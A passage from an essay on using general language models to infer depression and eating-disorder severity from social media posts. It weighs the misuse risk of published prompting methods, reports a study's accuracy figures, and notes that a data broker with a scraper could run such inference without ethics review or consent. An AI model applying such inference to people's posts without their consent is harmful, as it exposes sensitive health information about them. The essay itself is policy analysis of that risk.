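Until recently, both sides could assume that the models came from specialists, and critics could hope that companies would find it hard to start building them if researchers stopped. That hope has mostly gone because general models can now fill in the questionnaires, so people can ask one about depression even if researchers refuse to publish a depression model. Xu and colleagues' method even transferred to an eating disorder questionnaire, with its questions swapped in and the prompts adapted.

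Published methods still affect how accurate these inferences are. Xu and colleagues tested an older questionnaire method and their own on the same users with the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The older method put 19 per cent of users in the right severity band, which is worse than guessing at random among the four bands, while the new one got 52 per cent right. Their method consists of instructions and a way of choosing posts, which they cannot withdraw after publication. Researchers who worry about misuse therefore have more reason to consider which methods to describe in full than whether to release model weights.

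General models also weaken the supporters' case, because if any clinic can get a score from an ordinary language model, another specialised classifier adds less than it did in 2018. Researchers still need to learn when the scores are wrong, which requires consenting patients, proper diagnoses and people from groups that earlier studies left out. Di Cara and Haworth defend their own research partly on these grounds, arguing that much of the field has made big claims from poor data and that showing when the methods fail would reduce harm. A good test of a score can embarrass the company that sells it or give the company an accuracy figure to advertise. Embarrassment seems more likely at present, judging by how often the models have failed on data from sources they weren't trained on.

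Current safeguards most restrict the use that supporters prefer. A hospital that wanted to monitor consenting patients' posts on X would have to deal with the developer rule, an ethics board and a journal's requirements. A broker using a scraper and a downloaded model would face none of these. Letting patients download their own posts and give them to the hospital would avoid the developer rule without giving anyone else access to X's data.
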